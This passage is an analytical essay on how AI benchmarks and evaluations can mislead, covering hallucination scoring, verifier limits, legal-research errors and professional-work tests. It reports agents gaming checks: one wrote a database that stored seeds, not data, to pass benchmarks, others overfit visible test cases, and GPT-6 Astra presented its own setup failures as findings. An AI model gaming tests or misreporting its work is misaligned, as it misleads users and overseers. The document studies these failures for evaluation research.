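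People make mistakes on simple questions. Kelly and colleagues tested people on candidate tasks for their benchmark that were meant to be easy. Using only pen and paper or a plain notepad, people got 80.3% of the answers right, and 90.8% on the tasks the researchers kept. People can also be inconsistent in the same ways as models. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), both people and models know that soup gets warmer when somebody turns on the stove, but both can make mistakes when the soup is on the table.

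Some alterations to a question make its original answer wrong. For *Adaptive Distraction* (2025), five students checked 800 questions to which a program had added distracting material. The original answer was still right for 91% to 99% of them, depending on the benchmark. A model's score could therefore fall by several points even if the model made no mistakes.

Afrasyab found a more extreme example in a test that removed the description of the patient and added the option "There is not enough information to answer this question." On MedMCQA, another medical benchmark, all four models chose one of the other options 86% to 92% of the time. They were often right to do so, because many of the questions were short enough to answer without the description.

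Altering test questions can also change how a model guesses. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removed the nouns from questions about whether one sentence follows from another. One model then gave the same answer to at least 96% of the questions in each of three benchmarks. For another model, correcting for this kind of bias towards certain answers recovered up to 10 points of accuracy, so its raw score was too low to reflect all the information it had kept.

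Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, dealt with several of these problems. They used mathematics, where answers are easier to verify, and removed ambiguous questions, leaving 1,118. They deleted the correct option, let models abstain without penalty, and deducted a point for a wrong choice. For their main analysis, they counted only questions the model had previously solved in all three runs. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 10% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 19% of the time.

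Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 31% of the questions when the instructions mentioned only the penalty, but on 9% when they also told it to abstain if no option was valid. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. The model apparently made many of its errors by answering as if one of the options had to be right, as most people taking an exam would.

Even with this design, researchers should run the original questions again alongside the altered ones. A model that solves a question 90% of the time has a 73% chance of solving it three times in a row, and would still fail one in ten further attempts at the unaltered question. For a fair comparison, an expert should also check the alterations, the instructions should explain the rules, and people should take both versions under the same conditions as the model. The human results matter most for claims about whether a model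 reasons as well as a person. A hospital deciding whether to use the model mainly needs the error rate on questions like those its doctors will ask.

### Agents that fit the examples

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden tests to study coding agents that build other agents. In ten of its 25 tasks, the coding agent must build a complete new agent, such as one that translates scientific papers. In another ten it must add features to an existing product, and in the remaining five it must improve a working agent.

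For each new agent, the builder received written requirements and two example cases. It could submit up to ten versions and see how each one scored on the examples. The researchers then froze the finished agent and ran it on six hidden cases, which also tested parts of the requirements that the examples did not cover. An AI judge scored the results from 0 to 100.

Five models each attempted the ten tasks that required building a new agent. The 50 attempts averaged 11.2 on the hidden cases, and 20 scored zero, including eight from Qwen3.6, the weakest builder. The eleven attempts that finished with at least 90 on the visible examples averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases.

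Overfitting explains only part of this collapse. Of the 270 recorded runs on hidden cases, 157 (58%) failed before the judge could grade them, nearly all because they crashed or ran out of time. Failed runs score zero, so the published scores imply that the 113 graded runs averaged about 27. If the failed runs had done equally well, the overall average would have risen from 11 to about 27, which is still poor.

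The failures cannot be divided neatly between overfitting and faulty execution, because overfitting can cause a crash. Qwen3.6 built a database agent that scored 96 on the examples. Its 2,073 lines of code looked for phrases from the two examples and ran queries written for them. On five of the six hidden requests, it found none of those phrases and crashed within a hundredth of a second. On the sixth, it looked for a table that did not exist. Other crashes were unrelated to the examples. For instance, one agent crashed when it tried to install software in a folder it was not allowed to change.

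The five improvement tasks give cleaner evidence of overfitting, because the visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. The builders' chosen versions gained an average of 13.1 points on visible cases but only 1.8 on hidden ones. In 14 of the 25 attempts, the builder had tailored the agent to the visible cases. One agent built by DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorted tasks by keyword and followed a prepared plan for each type. It gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the hidden ones. Some of the difference between the average visible and hidden gains is probably luck, since choosing the version with the best visible score favours versions that happened to do well on those cases.

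Individual builders' scores are not very reliable. Most of the main results come from building each agent once, and when GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one of the product tasks three times, it scored 33, 33 and 91. But the difference between visible and hidden cases persisted in a follow-up that gave the new agents two and a half times as long to run. There, a newer DeepSeek model averaged 70.3 on the last visible test and 31.5 on the hidden cases.

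### The database that stopped storing data

A hidden test helps only if it differs from the visible one in the right way. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write key-value stores, simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. After about 12 rounds without progress, one database suddenly became about six times faster. The gain surprised a human reviewer, who read the code.

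The benchmark computed each test value from its key and a small number called a seed. The agent had worked this out, so its database kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value whenever the benchmark read it. The database passed every check because the values were correct, even though it no longer stored them.

One of the project's example specifications has 250 million values of 100 bytes each, or 25 gigabytes, and allows 8 gigabytes of memory. Storing the seeds instead of the values would take only 4 gigabytes. But the database would be useless for a real customer's names and account balances, because no formula can recreate them. A hidden test that used the same formula would not have caught the problem.

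Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, use this case to distinguish two gaps. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they wrote down. Here, nobody had written that the database must preserve any value a customer supplies. The model gap is the difference between the conditions a test assumes and those in the real world. Here, the test values were predictable and real ones are not. ("Model" in this phrase means a description of the world and has nothing to do with language models.)

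Fixing one of these problems can leave the other in place. If the researchers had only added the missing requirement, the database would still have passed because the test values were predictable. Making the values unpredictable would have stopped this trick, but that change alone would have left the requirement missing. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) similarly argues that hidden tests stop a builder from fitting its work to the tests but cannot show that the requirements or the assumed conditions are right.

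The requirement gap is the less convincing explanation for this failure. Liu and colleagues' example specification already requires a read to return the last value written, and the fake database would break that rule as soon as a customer saved their own value. The predictable test values may therefore explain the whole failure.

Liu and colleagues recommend including hidden randomness in the values and checking that the data survive a restart. They also added an AI auditor that looks for cheating and writes new tests. The finished system produced databases that beat the best existing ones on all 18 specifications, by up to 4.6 times, so large gains were possible without cheating.

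Whether a design counts as a shortcut can depend on where people will use it. Another of the agents' databases ran faster because every key in its test data was a whole number from one dense range, so it could use the key directly as a storage position. With names as keys, it would have silently returned wrong data. Liu and colleagues suggest scrambling the keys to prevent this. If the customer's keys really will be numbers like that, they would instead write this into the specification and keep the faster design.

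## Telling right answers from wrong ones

The fake database passed every check, so its first customers would have discovered the fault only when they lost their data. If it had crashed during testing, a programmer would have discarded it within minutes. People can get good work from a system that is often wrong if they can easily spot its mistakes and try again, but even occasional mistakes can be dangerous when they can't do this.

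Suppose an analyst needs 60 minutes to write a report and 10 minutes to check an AI's draft. The analyst catches every wrong draft and rewrites it from scratch. If a share p of the drafts is right, each report takes 10 + 60(1 − p) minutes on average, so the AI saves time if more than one draft in six is right. If checking takes 50 minutes, more than five in six have to be right.

### Calibration and discrimination

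The analyst could save more time by checking only the doubtful drafts, if the AI's stated confidence identified them. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this to weather forecasting: when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time.

A well-calibrated system may still be poor at discrimination, which means separating right answers from wrong ones. The table shows three imaginary systems that give the same ten answers, five of them right, with different levels of confidence.

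| Answer | Result | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| 2 | Right | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| 3 | Right | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| 4 | Right | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| 5 | Wrong | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 6 | Right | 50% | 20% | 99% |
| 7 | Wrong | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| 8 | Wrong | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| 9 | Wrong | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| 10 | Wrong | 50% | 20% | 90% |

System A is perfectly calibrated because it is 50% confident in each answer and half of them are right. But its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones, so its discrimination score is 0.5, the same as guessing. System B is also perfectly calibrated, because four of its five answers at 80% confidence are right and one of its five answers at 20% is. Its discrimination score is 0.8. System C is badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 94.5%, but its discrimination score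 is a perfect 1.

A user with time to check five answers would find two or three of A's errors on average, four of B's and all five of C's. Users can also correct for C's overconfidence once they learn that "90%" means the answer is wrong, but no relabelling can make A's confidence informative. Calibration still matters when a user must decide whether an answer is safe enough to act on. In the Princeton tests, newer agents were better calibrated than older ones, but on GAIA they were no better at discrimination.

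### Why tests reward guessing

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement from a language model. Kalai and colleagues trace some hallucinations to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but they argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this.

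Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore scores higher on average by guessing than by declining to answer, even when it is unlikely to be right. A random guess at someone's birthday, for example, is right about once in 365 tries. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

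OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then:

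p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 paper prints 2, an error that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects). A model with a 90% chance of being right should answer, because its expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. With a 60% chance it should decline, because answering would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average. At a threshold of 50%, where a wrong answer loses one point, the SimpleQA results above would give gpt-5-thinking-mini −4 points per 100 questions and o4-mini −51.

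The proposal would put this rule in the main benchmarks that developers compete on, because a separate hallucination test is easy to ignore. It would also state the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. Otherwise models couldn't adapt to it, and a harsh penalty would favor cautious models while a mild one would favor models that guess more.

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how many hallucinations are due to grading. Developers can train models to decline even when this lowers their scores, as OpenAI's own example suggests. A penalty also can't give a model information it lacks. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that such a rule creates an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model can estimate its chance of being right. At a threshold of 75%, System A would decline all ten questions, including the five it would have got right.

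### What changed in 2026

Models have become much better at a test that penalises wrong answers. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. At launch, the best models scored slightly above 0. The highest score in the company's ranking was 44 by September 2026 and is now 67, achieved by Claude Fable 5.2.

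Most of the recent gain seems to come from broader knowledge. Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 67% of questions and scored 43, so it was wrong on about 24% and gave no scored answer on about 9%. Fable 5.2 was right on 79%, wrong on about 12%, and again gave no scored answer on about 9%. When Fable 5.2 did not give the right answer, it still gave a wrong one more than half the time. Halving wrong answers is a great improvement for users, but the model apparently did not decline more often.

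Grading has changed less. In May, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a new version of the argument in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They propose "open rubric" versions of existing benchmarks, in which the model is told how errors are penalised. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) names the benchmarks AA-Omniscience and FACTS as examples of scoring that accounts for declined answers. It also lists several training methods that reward a model for declining to answer, though their developers still grade the trained model's answers as right or wrong.

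Training one model to apply any threshold a user chooses has also proved hard. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt in which researchers varied the threshold during training. They attributed its failure to the wide range of thresholds, which made it hard for the model to learn a consistent strategy.

### How much a check helps

If a system's confidence is a poor guide, users need a verifier, meaning any person, test or program that accepts or rejects an output. Suppose a share p of outputs is right, and the verifier accepts a share s of the right outputs and a share f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted outputs that are right is:

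ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The table uses a verifier that accepts 90% of right outputs and 10% of wrong ones, and applies it to 1,000 outputs.

| Outputs that are right | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Accepted outputs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 810 | 10 | 99% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

A poor system remains unreliable even with a verifier that would make a good system excellent, because it produces so many wrong outputs that the few the verifier misses outnumber the right ones. If only 10% of outputs are right, the verifier must accept no more than about one in every 1,000 wrong outputs for 99% of accepted outputs to be right.

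This limits what a developer can achieve by resampling, which means generating new outputs until one passes. If a model solves a programming problem 10% of the time and the developer uses the verifier in the table, the first program that passes has a 50% chance of being right. Allowing a million attempts makes it almost certain that a program will pass, but that program still has a 50% chance of being right. A model that solves the problem 60% of the time would be right more often with one attempt and no verifier.

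In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested models on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. They used the benchmark's original tests to decide which programs to accept, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests to find out which accepted programs were wrong. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited computing power.

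More attempts can make the results worse. Programs that pass on the first attempt mostly come from easy problems, while those that pass only on the fiftieth tend to come from hard ones, where p is low and a larger share of the accepted programs is wrong. Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for each correct program and deducted between zero and eight for each faulty one that passed. Whenever there was a deduction, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. For weak models it was sometimes zero. With a deduction of three points, using accepted programs raises the score only when more than 75% of them are right, by the same calculation as for the three-point penalty for wrong answers.

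The models are from 2024, and most of the difference between them came from problems with poor tests. Current models would do far better on HumanEval, and developers can write better tests. But the formula applies to any model, and the agents that built the fake database also kept generating new versions until one passed an imperfect check.

A proof checker avoids the limit because it almost never accepts a wrong proof (f is practically zero). However rarely the model succeeds, every accepted proof is right, provided that someone has confirmed that the theorem being checked is the intended one. Stroebl and colleagues note that wrongly rejecting good outputs matters less, since the model can simply try again. A model that finds a proof once in 1,000 attempts needs about 1,000 attempts, which may cost little. If a human expert had to spend an hour checking each one, the search would take about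 half a working year, and the expert would probably miss some errors.

### A million steps without an error

Some tasks without a proof checker can still be checked very accurately with little computation. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

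The researchers used a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, for each move. The input contained a strategy for the whole puzzle, the positions of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new positions. The software repeated each call until one answer had appeared three more times than any other, then passed the positions from that answer to the next call.

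If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance that the right answer gets k votes ahead first is:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Suppose one vote in 1,000 is wrong. Accepting the first vote each time would lead to about 1,050 errors over the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes would reduce this to about one error, and a lead of three to about 0.001, so the system would have a 99.9% chance of finishing without an error. The system made no errors in the actual run.

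The calculation assumes that errors in different votes are independent. This was nearly true. When the researchers ran 10,000 sampled moves twice, the model never got the same move wrong both times. They also discarded answers that were badly formatted or unusually long, since these were more often wrong and tended to share the same mistakes. Even so, one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

The puzzle suited this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy and knew in advance how to divide the work. Each step was tiny, and the disks' positions contained everything the next call needed. Two votes for the same move were identical, so software could count them without judging their quality. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle, but they chose it to study long chains of steps. They leave open how many important problems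 can be divided this way.

Voting does not help when the most common answer is wrong. On METR's tasks, repeated runs by the same agent usually all succeeded or all failed, so a vote between those runs would rarely correct a mistake. Many expert tasks also don't produce identical answers that can be counted. Ten legal memos could reach the same conclusion in different words, or all rely on the same misread case.

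### False statements in legal research

Mistakes are much harder to spot in legal research, where they can look exactly like correct answers until someone reads the source. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three legal research tools that search a legal database for relevant documents and add them to a language model's input. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for one of the tools.

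The researchers registered 202 questions in advance so they could not choose ones the tools failed. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the answer. Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of questions and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on 17% and gave incomplete answers or refused on more than 60%.

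The advertisement could be true in a narrow sense, because a link can lead to a real case that does not support the answer. Westlaw's tool, for example, gave the opposite of the Supreme Court's ruling in *Robers v. United States*. Checking that the case exists would not reveal this. A lawyer has to open the decision, distinguish the court's ruling from the arguments it rejected, and check whether a later decision overruled it. Magesh and colleagues also found that Westlaw's tool repeated rules from overruled cases without citing those cases, which made some of its most doubtful statements the hardest to check.

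Even experts sometimes disagreed about how to label an answer. When another assessor independently marked 48 of the answers as correct, incomplete or hallucinated, the labels matched 85% of the time. The tests date from spring 2024 and LexisNexis has since released a newer version, so the percentages are weak evidence of how today's products perform.

More recent evidence comes from researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. Charlotin listed 1,398 by early May 2026, and Vaquill, a legal technology company, reported 2,184 on 12 October. The increase is not evidence that AI tools are getting worse, because more people use them now, courts are looking harder for mistakes, and nobody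 knows how many filings used AI without a problem.

The database does show that errors still get past people whose job is to catch them. Many entries involve people representing themselves, but others involve lawyers. A few entries from April 2026 name specialist products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. That month a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on sources that did not exist. Penalties can be heavy. In October, Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reported that a New York judge had ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who uncovered his false citations.

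Most of the recent entries involve invented cases, which an opponent or a judge can expose with a quick search. Misdescribed real cases take longer to find, so the database probably misses more of them. Markus Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee, who learned that his filing attributed nonexistent quotations to real cases. His correction removed the quotation marks but left his inaccurate account of the decisions in place.

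## What counts as expert level

"Expert level" can mean what experts usually do or what they are supposed to do. The lawyer who corrected the quotation marks but left his inaccurate account of the cases unchanged was an expert by most definitions, yet his filing fell short of what a court expects. AI companies seldom specify which standard they mean. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as having the intelligence of "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything", which could refer to either standard.

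Suppose an AI system designs windows for houses. Its drawings are attractive, but one in 20 has a wrong dimension, and another one in 20 specifies ordinary glass where building codes require safety glass.

| Standard | How the AI does |
|---|---|
| Passing the experts' exam | It answers 95% of the written questions correctly and passes easily |
| Matching the average practitioner | It does, because the average designer makes both mistakes equally often |
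| Matching the best practitioner | It doesn't, because the best designer makes either mistake once in 200 drawings |
| Being preferred by experts in a blind comparison | Experts who see its drawing beside a designer's, without knowing which is which, choose the AI's 70% of the time |
| Being accepted by a client | Clients accept 19 drawings in 20. They refuse windows that don't fit but don't know the rule about glass |
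| Making no error an expert would call disqualifying | 18 drawings in 20 are free of such errors |

This system could truthfully be advertised by a company as better than experts and called unsafe by a building inspector. The exam is probably the weakest evidence of the six, because an AI system that passes may lack the other skills a human candidate would have.

### Tests of professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test that relies on blind comparison. Its tasks come from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years' experience. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which (*ShellBench*, 2026). GPT-5.2, which is now about a year old, did as well as the professional or better in 74.9% of cases, according to Perrett and colleagues.

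The score counts ties as successes for the AI, so an AI can score well above 50% without being better than the professionals. An AI whose work is exactly as good as theirs would score 50% if there were no ties, but 75% if half the comparisons were ties, because it would also win half of the rest. GPT-5.2's score of 74.9% therefore doesn't prove that it usually did better than the professionals. Because the score only counts successes, it also doesn't measure how bad GPT-5.2's work was in the quarter of comparisons it lost.

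AI agents do far worse on the Remote Labor Index, created in 2025 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). It consists of 240 paid projects from freelance platforms such as Upwork, in fields including architecture, video editing and game development. Evaluators compare the AI's files with a human freelancer's and decide whether a client would pay for the AI's work. At launch, the best agent succeeded on six projects (2.5%). By June 2026 the best score was ten projects (4.17%), from Claude Opus 4.6, according to Human Resources Director's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026).

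Udari Madhushani Sehwag, who worked on the index at Scale AI, explained the low scores with the example of a beautiful window design that has the wrong dimensions. No client would pay for it. But evaluators sometimes preferred the AI's work to the human's for logos and similar images. A logo has few measurements to get wrong, and its quality depends mostly on whether people like it.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han et al., 2026) uses no human judges. The team at the University of California, Berkeley, worked with more than 250 professionals to collect about 1,500 tasks, many of them projects that had taken the professionals days or weeks. Software checks an agent's files against an expert's reference answer, so every task needed a checkable result. "Design an RPG game with monsters" did not qualify, but reproducing an existing game did, because a program could compare the maps and characters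 with the original.

The best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex, fully completed 26.2% of the tasks and 8.6% of the hardest ones, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (July 2026). Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, completed none of the hardest tasks. Sun and colleagues note that the same Codex system scores 82% on Terminal-Bench, a popular benchmark of work done by typing commands. Many of their own tasks also require professional software with menus and windows, such as design or video-editing programs.

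*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 130 similar tasks in healthcare and finance. Professionals wrote the tasks, each of which would take a person about two working days. An AI judge marks each attempt against a list of criteria, typically around 50, and the attempt passes only if it meets all of them. Claude Opus 5.5 came first of 30 systems, passing on 24.7% of attempts in healthcare and 23.9% in finance. The median system passed on 0.6% and 2.5%. Some agents accepted a claim in the request that the documents contradicted. Others built a consistent analysis on a wrong number, which makes the mistake hard for a reader to notice.

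Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met an average of 65% of the criteria for human employees. Yet Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little output that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

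*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two newest leading models and four others in November. None met the standard for employees either. But Epoch had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that work. Dropping tasks that AI can already do makes it look further from doing the job than it is.

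### Why the scores differ so much

| Evaluation | What counts as success | Best result | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts find the work as good as a professional's, or better | 74.9% | GPT-5.2 |
| Epoch AI (October) | Each criterion for employees that the work meets | 65% of criteria, no acceptable task | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra |
| Agents' Last Exam | The files fully pass the checks | 26.2% | GPT-5.5 |
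| DAYJOB | The work meets every expert criterion | 24.7% and 23.9% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Remote Labor Index | A client would pay for the work | 4.17% | Claude Opus 4.6 |

An agent's score depends heavily on the rule for passing. Suppose an agent has a 97% chance of meeting each of 48 criteria, independently of the others. It meets 97% of the criteria on average, but it meets all 48 in only 0.97^48, or 23%, of its attempts. Epoch's method would give this agent a score of 97%, and DAYJOB's would give it 23%. Under GDPval, the AI's work only has to be at least as good as one professional's, and the professional may have missed a few criteria too.

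The scores also depend on the tasks. Unlike a written report, a freelance project in architecture or animation may require an agent to produce large visual files and spot visual errors in them. The models also come from different months of a year in which AI improved quickly. The Remote Labor Index score is from a February model, so current models may well do better.

These five evaluations differ in their tasks, models and standards, so their scores can't show how much of the difference comes from the standard. To measure that, researchers have to judge the same work by two standards.

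### Code that passes the tests but not the review

METR (2026) did this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An agent writes a patch (a change to the code), which counts as correct if it passes automated tests. In a real project, a patch also has to satisfy the maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into the code. METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches by five AI models, without telling them who or what had written each one.

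After adjustment for inconsistent reviewing, about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged into the project. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others failed to fix the problem or broke something else in the program.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them, so METR treats 68% as a perfect score. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. With only 47 human patches in the sample, the true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, so the model's adjusted score could be from 42% to 62%.

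To check whether the maintainers were just being fussy about style, METR counted as acceptable every patch they considered more than 80% of the way there. The scores were still about half of what the tests suggested. A fairer objection is that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments on it. METR accepts this and thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

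Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that the tests in coding benchmarks are often based on one particular fix, so they can reject a different solution that works. METR checked for this and found that the tests had rejected valid patches on only one of 27 problems. In its sample, the tests were much more likely to pass a patch that maintainers would refuse than to fail one they would accept.

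### Judging work that has no answer key

Nobody can write a test for some expert work. The November study by Kinniment and colleagues at METR also included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers scored these and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The arguments probably came from the same rated collection that METR (2026) used to test Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

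Models are getting better at designing evaluations. METR rated newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and those from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". That bar may be lower than the standard a proposal would have to meet for METR's staff to use it. The result would also be more informative if METR had put human proposals through the same process, since researchers discard many of their own ideas too.

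Other evidence suggests that the weakness is in deciding what matters. When METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task in June, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. Yet the same model solved some difficult software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment at Epoch failed in a similar way, because the model wrote a working experiment but misunderstood the results.

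Judgment is also harder to train. Developers can reward a model automatically when its code passes a test or its answer to a mathematics problem is right. They can't easily do this for the choice of a research question, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

### Twenty attempts at one statistics problem

All these evaluations measure how often AI work is good enough. Perrett and colleagues also measured how much it varies and how large the errors are. They used a 2016 competition in which teams of statisticians wrote programs to estimate the effect of a treatment from data. This is hard because people who receive a treatment often differ from those who don't. For example, if doctors give a drug mainly to very sick patients, a simple comparison may make the drug look harmful.

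The organisers ran each program on 7,700 datasets that the contestants could not see. The organisers had simulated the treatment and its results, so they knew the true effect in each dataset. Perrett and colleagues gave the contestants' instructions to ChatGPT Codex 5.2 20 times and ran the resulting programs on the same data.

Three of the 20 programs did not run. Five made enormous errors. Another four made smaller errors but still did notably worse than the experts' programs. The remaining eight were about as accurate as the middle-ranking human entries, and none was as accurate as the best.

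Codex matched a typical expert's accuracy in 40% of its attempts and never matched the best expert's. Each program also had to give an uncertainty range that should contain the true effect 95% of the time. Even Codex's eight good programs gave wider ranges than most of the experts' programs did, and those ranges still contained the true effect less often.

The study measures errors in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the outcome varies from person to person. An effect of 0.8 standard deviations is large, and the worst program had a typical error of 219 billion. Typical errors had a spread of 0.029 across the human entries and 58 billion for Codex. Two programs account for nearly all of the Codex spread, which makes the comparison less informative, but without them the spread was still a terrible 709.

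The most absurd errors may be the least dangerous because they are easy to notice. Nobody would publish a treatment effect of 100 billion standard deviations, but a hurried analyst might believe the result of another program that was off by about three.

Most of the difference between good and bad programs came from the choice of method. The eight good programs used an existing, human-written package for a method called causal forests. In the nine worst programs that ran, Codex wrote a different method from scratch and made mistakes. A user who told Codex to use the package might have avoided most of the failures. Perrett and colleagues reply that such a user would be supplying the expertise that the model is supposed to have. This is a good reply to the claim that Codex can replace a statistician, but it doesn't show that statisticians shouldn't use Codex.

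The comparison was somewhat unfair to the AI, however. The statisticians entered finished work in a competition, while the 20 AI programs were drafts that nobody had selected or corrected. An expert would probably have discarded the eight worst after an afternoon of testing them on invented data. Perrett and colleagues also count nine programs as human work that the organisers built after the competition by combining the best methods. They tested only one model, which newer ones have since replaced. The study is good evidence that Codex 5.2 was erratic on this problem, but weak evidence about current models or agents that test their own code.

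### How reliable the experts are

The maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches, which shows that expert judgments are themselves noisy. *LEXam* (2025) had three legal experts independently mark 50 exam answers from 0 to 10. Their marks had a correlation of 0.70 and differed by about two points on average, so an answer that deserves a 5 could easily pass with one examiner and fail with another. A panel of AI models came closer to the average of two experts than the third expert did. The panel is therefore a good substitute for a typical examiner, although the panel and the examiners could all be wrong in the same way.

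Experts disagree most about difficult cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares how people and language models answer yes-or-no questions about texts from social science studies. When several models gave the same answer, experts agreed with one another 93% of the time. When the models disagreed, agreement between experts fell to 60%, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. For texts like these, "as accurate as an expert" means little, because there is hardly any expert consensus to measure accuracy against.

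Disagreement between reviewers also puts a ceiling on scores. If reviewers accept only 68% of good work, a perfect AI would score 68%, and people who don't know about the ceiling would think it fails about a third of the time. If two independent reviewers must both approve, the ceiling drops to 0.68², or 46%.

Measurements of human performance have a similar problem when researchers leave out people who fail. METR's task lengths ignore failed attempts, as ErnestScribbler points out, so the humans in this comparison succeed every time by definition. Suppose only 60% of professionals who attempt an eight-hour task complete it. An AI that completes it 50% of the time is almost as dependable as they are, but a reader who sees only "50%" will think it is half as dependable. Agents' Last Exam has the same problem, because its reference answers come from experts who finished the job. Another expert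 attempting the same task might fail the checks.

### The human error rate or a stricter one

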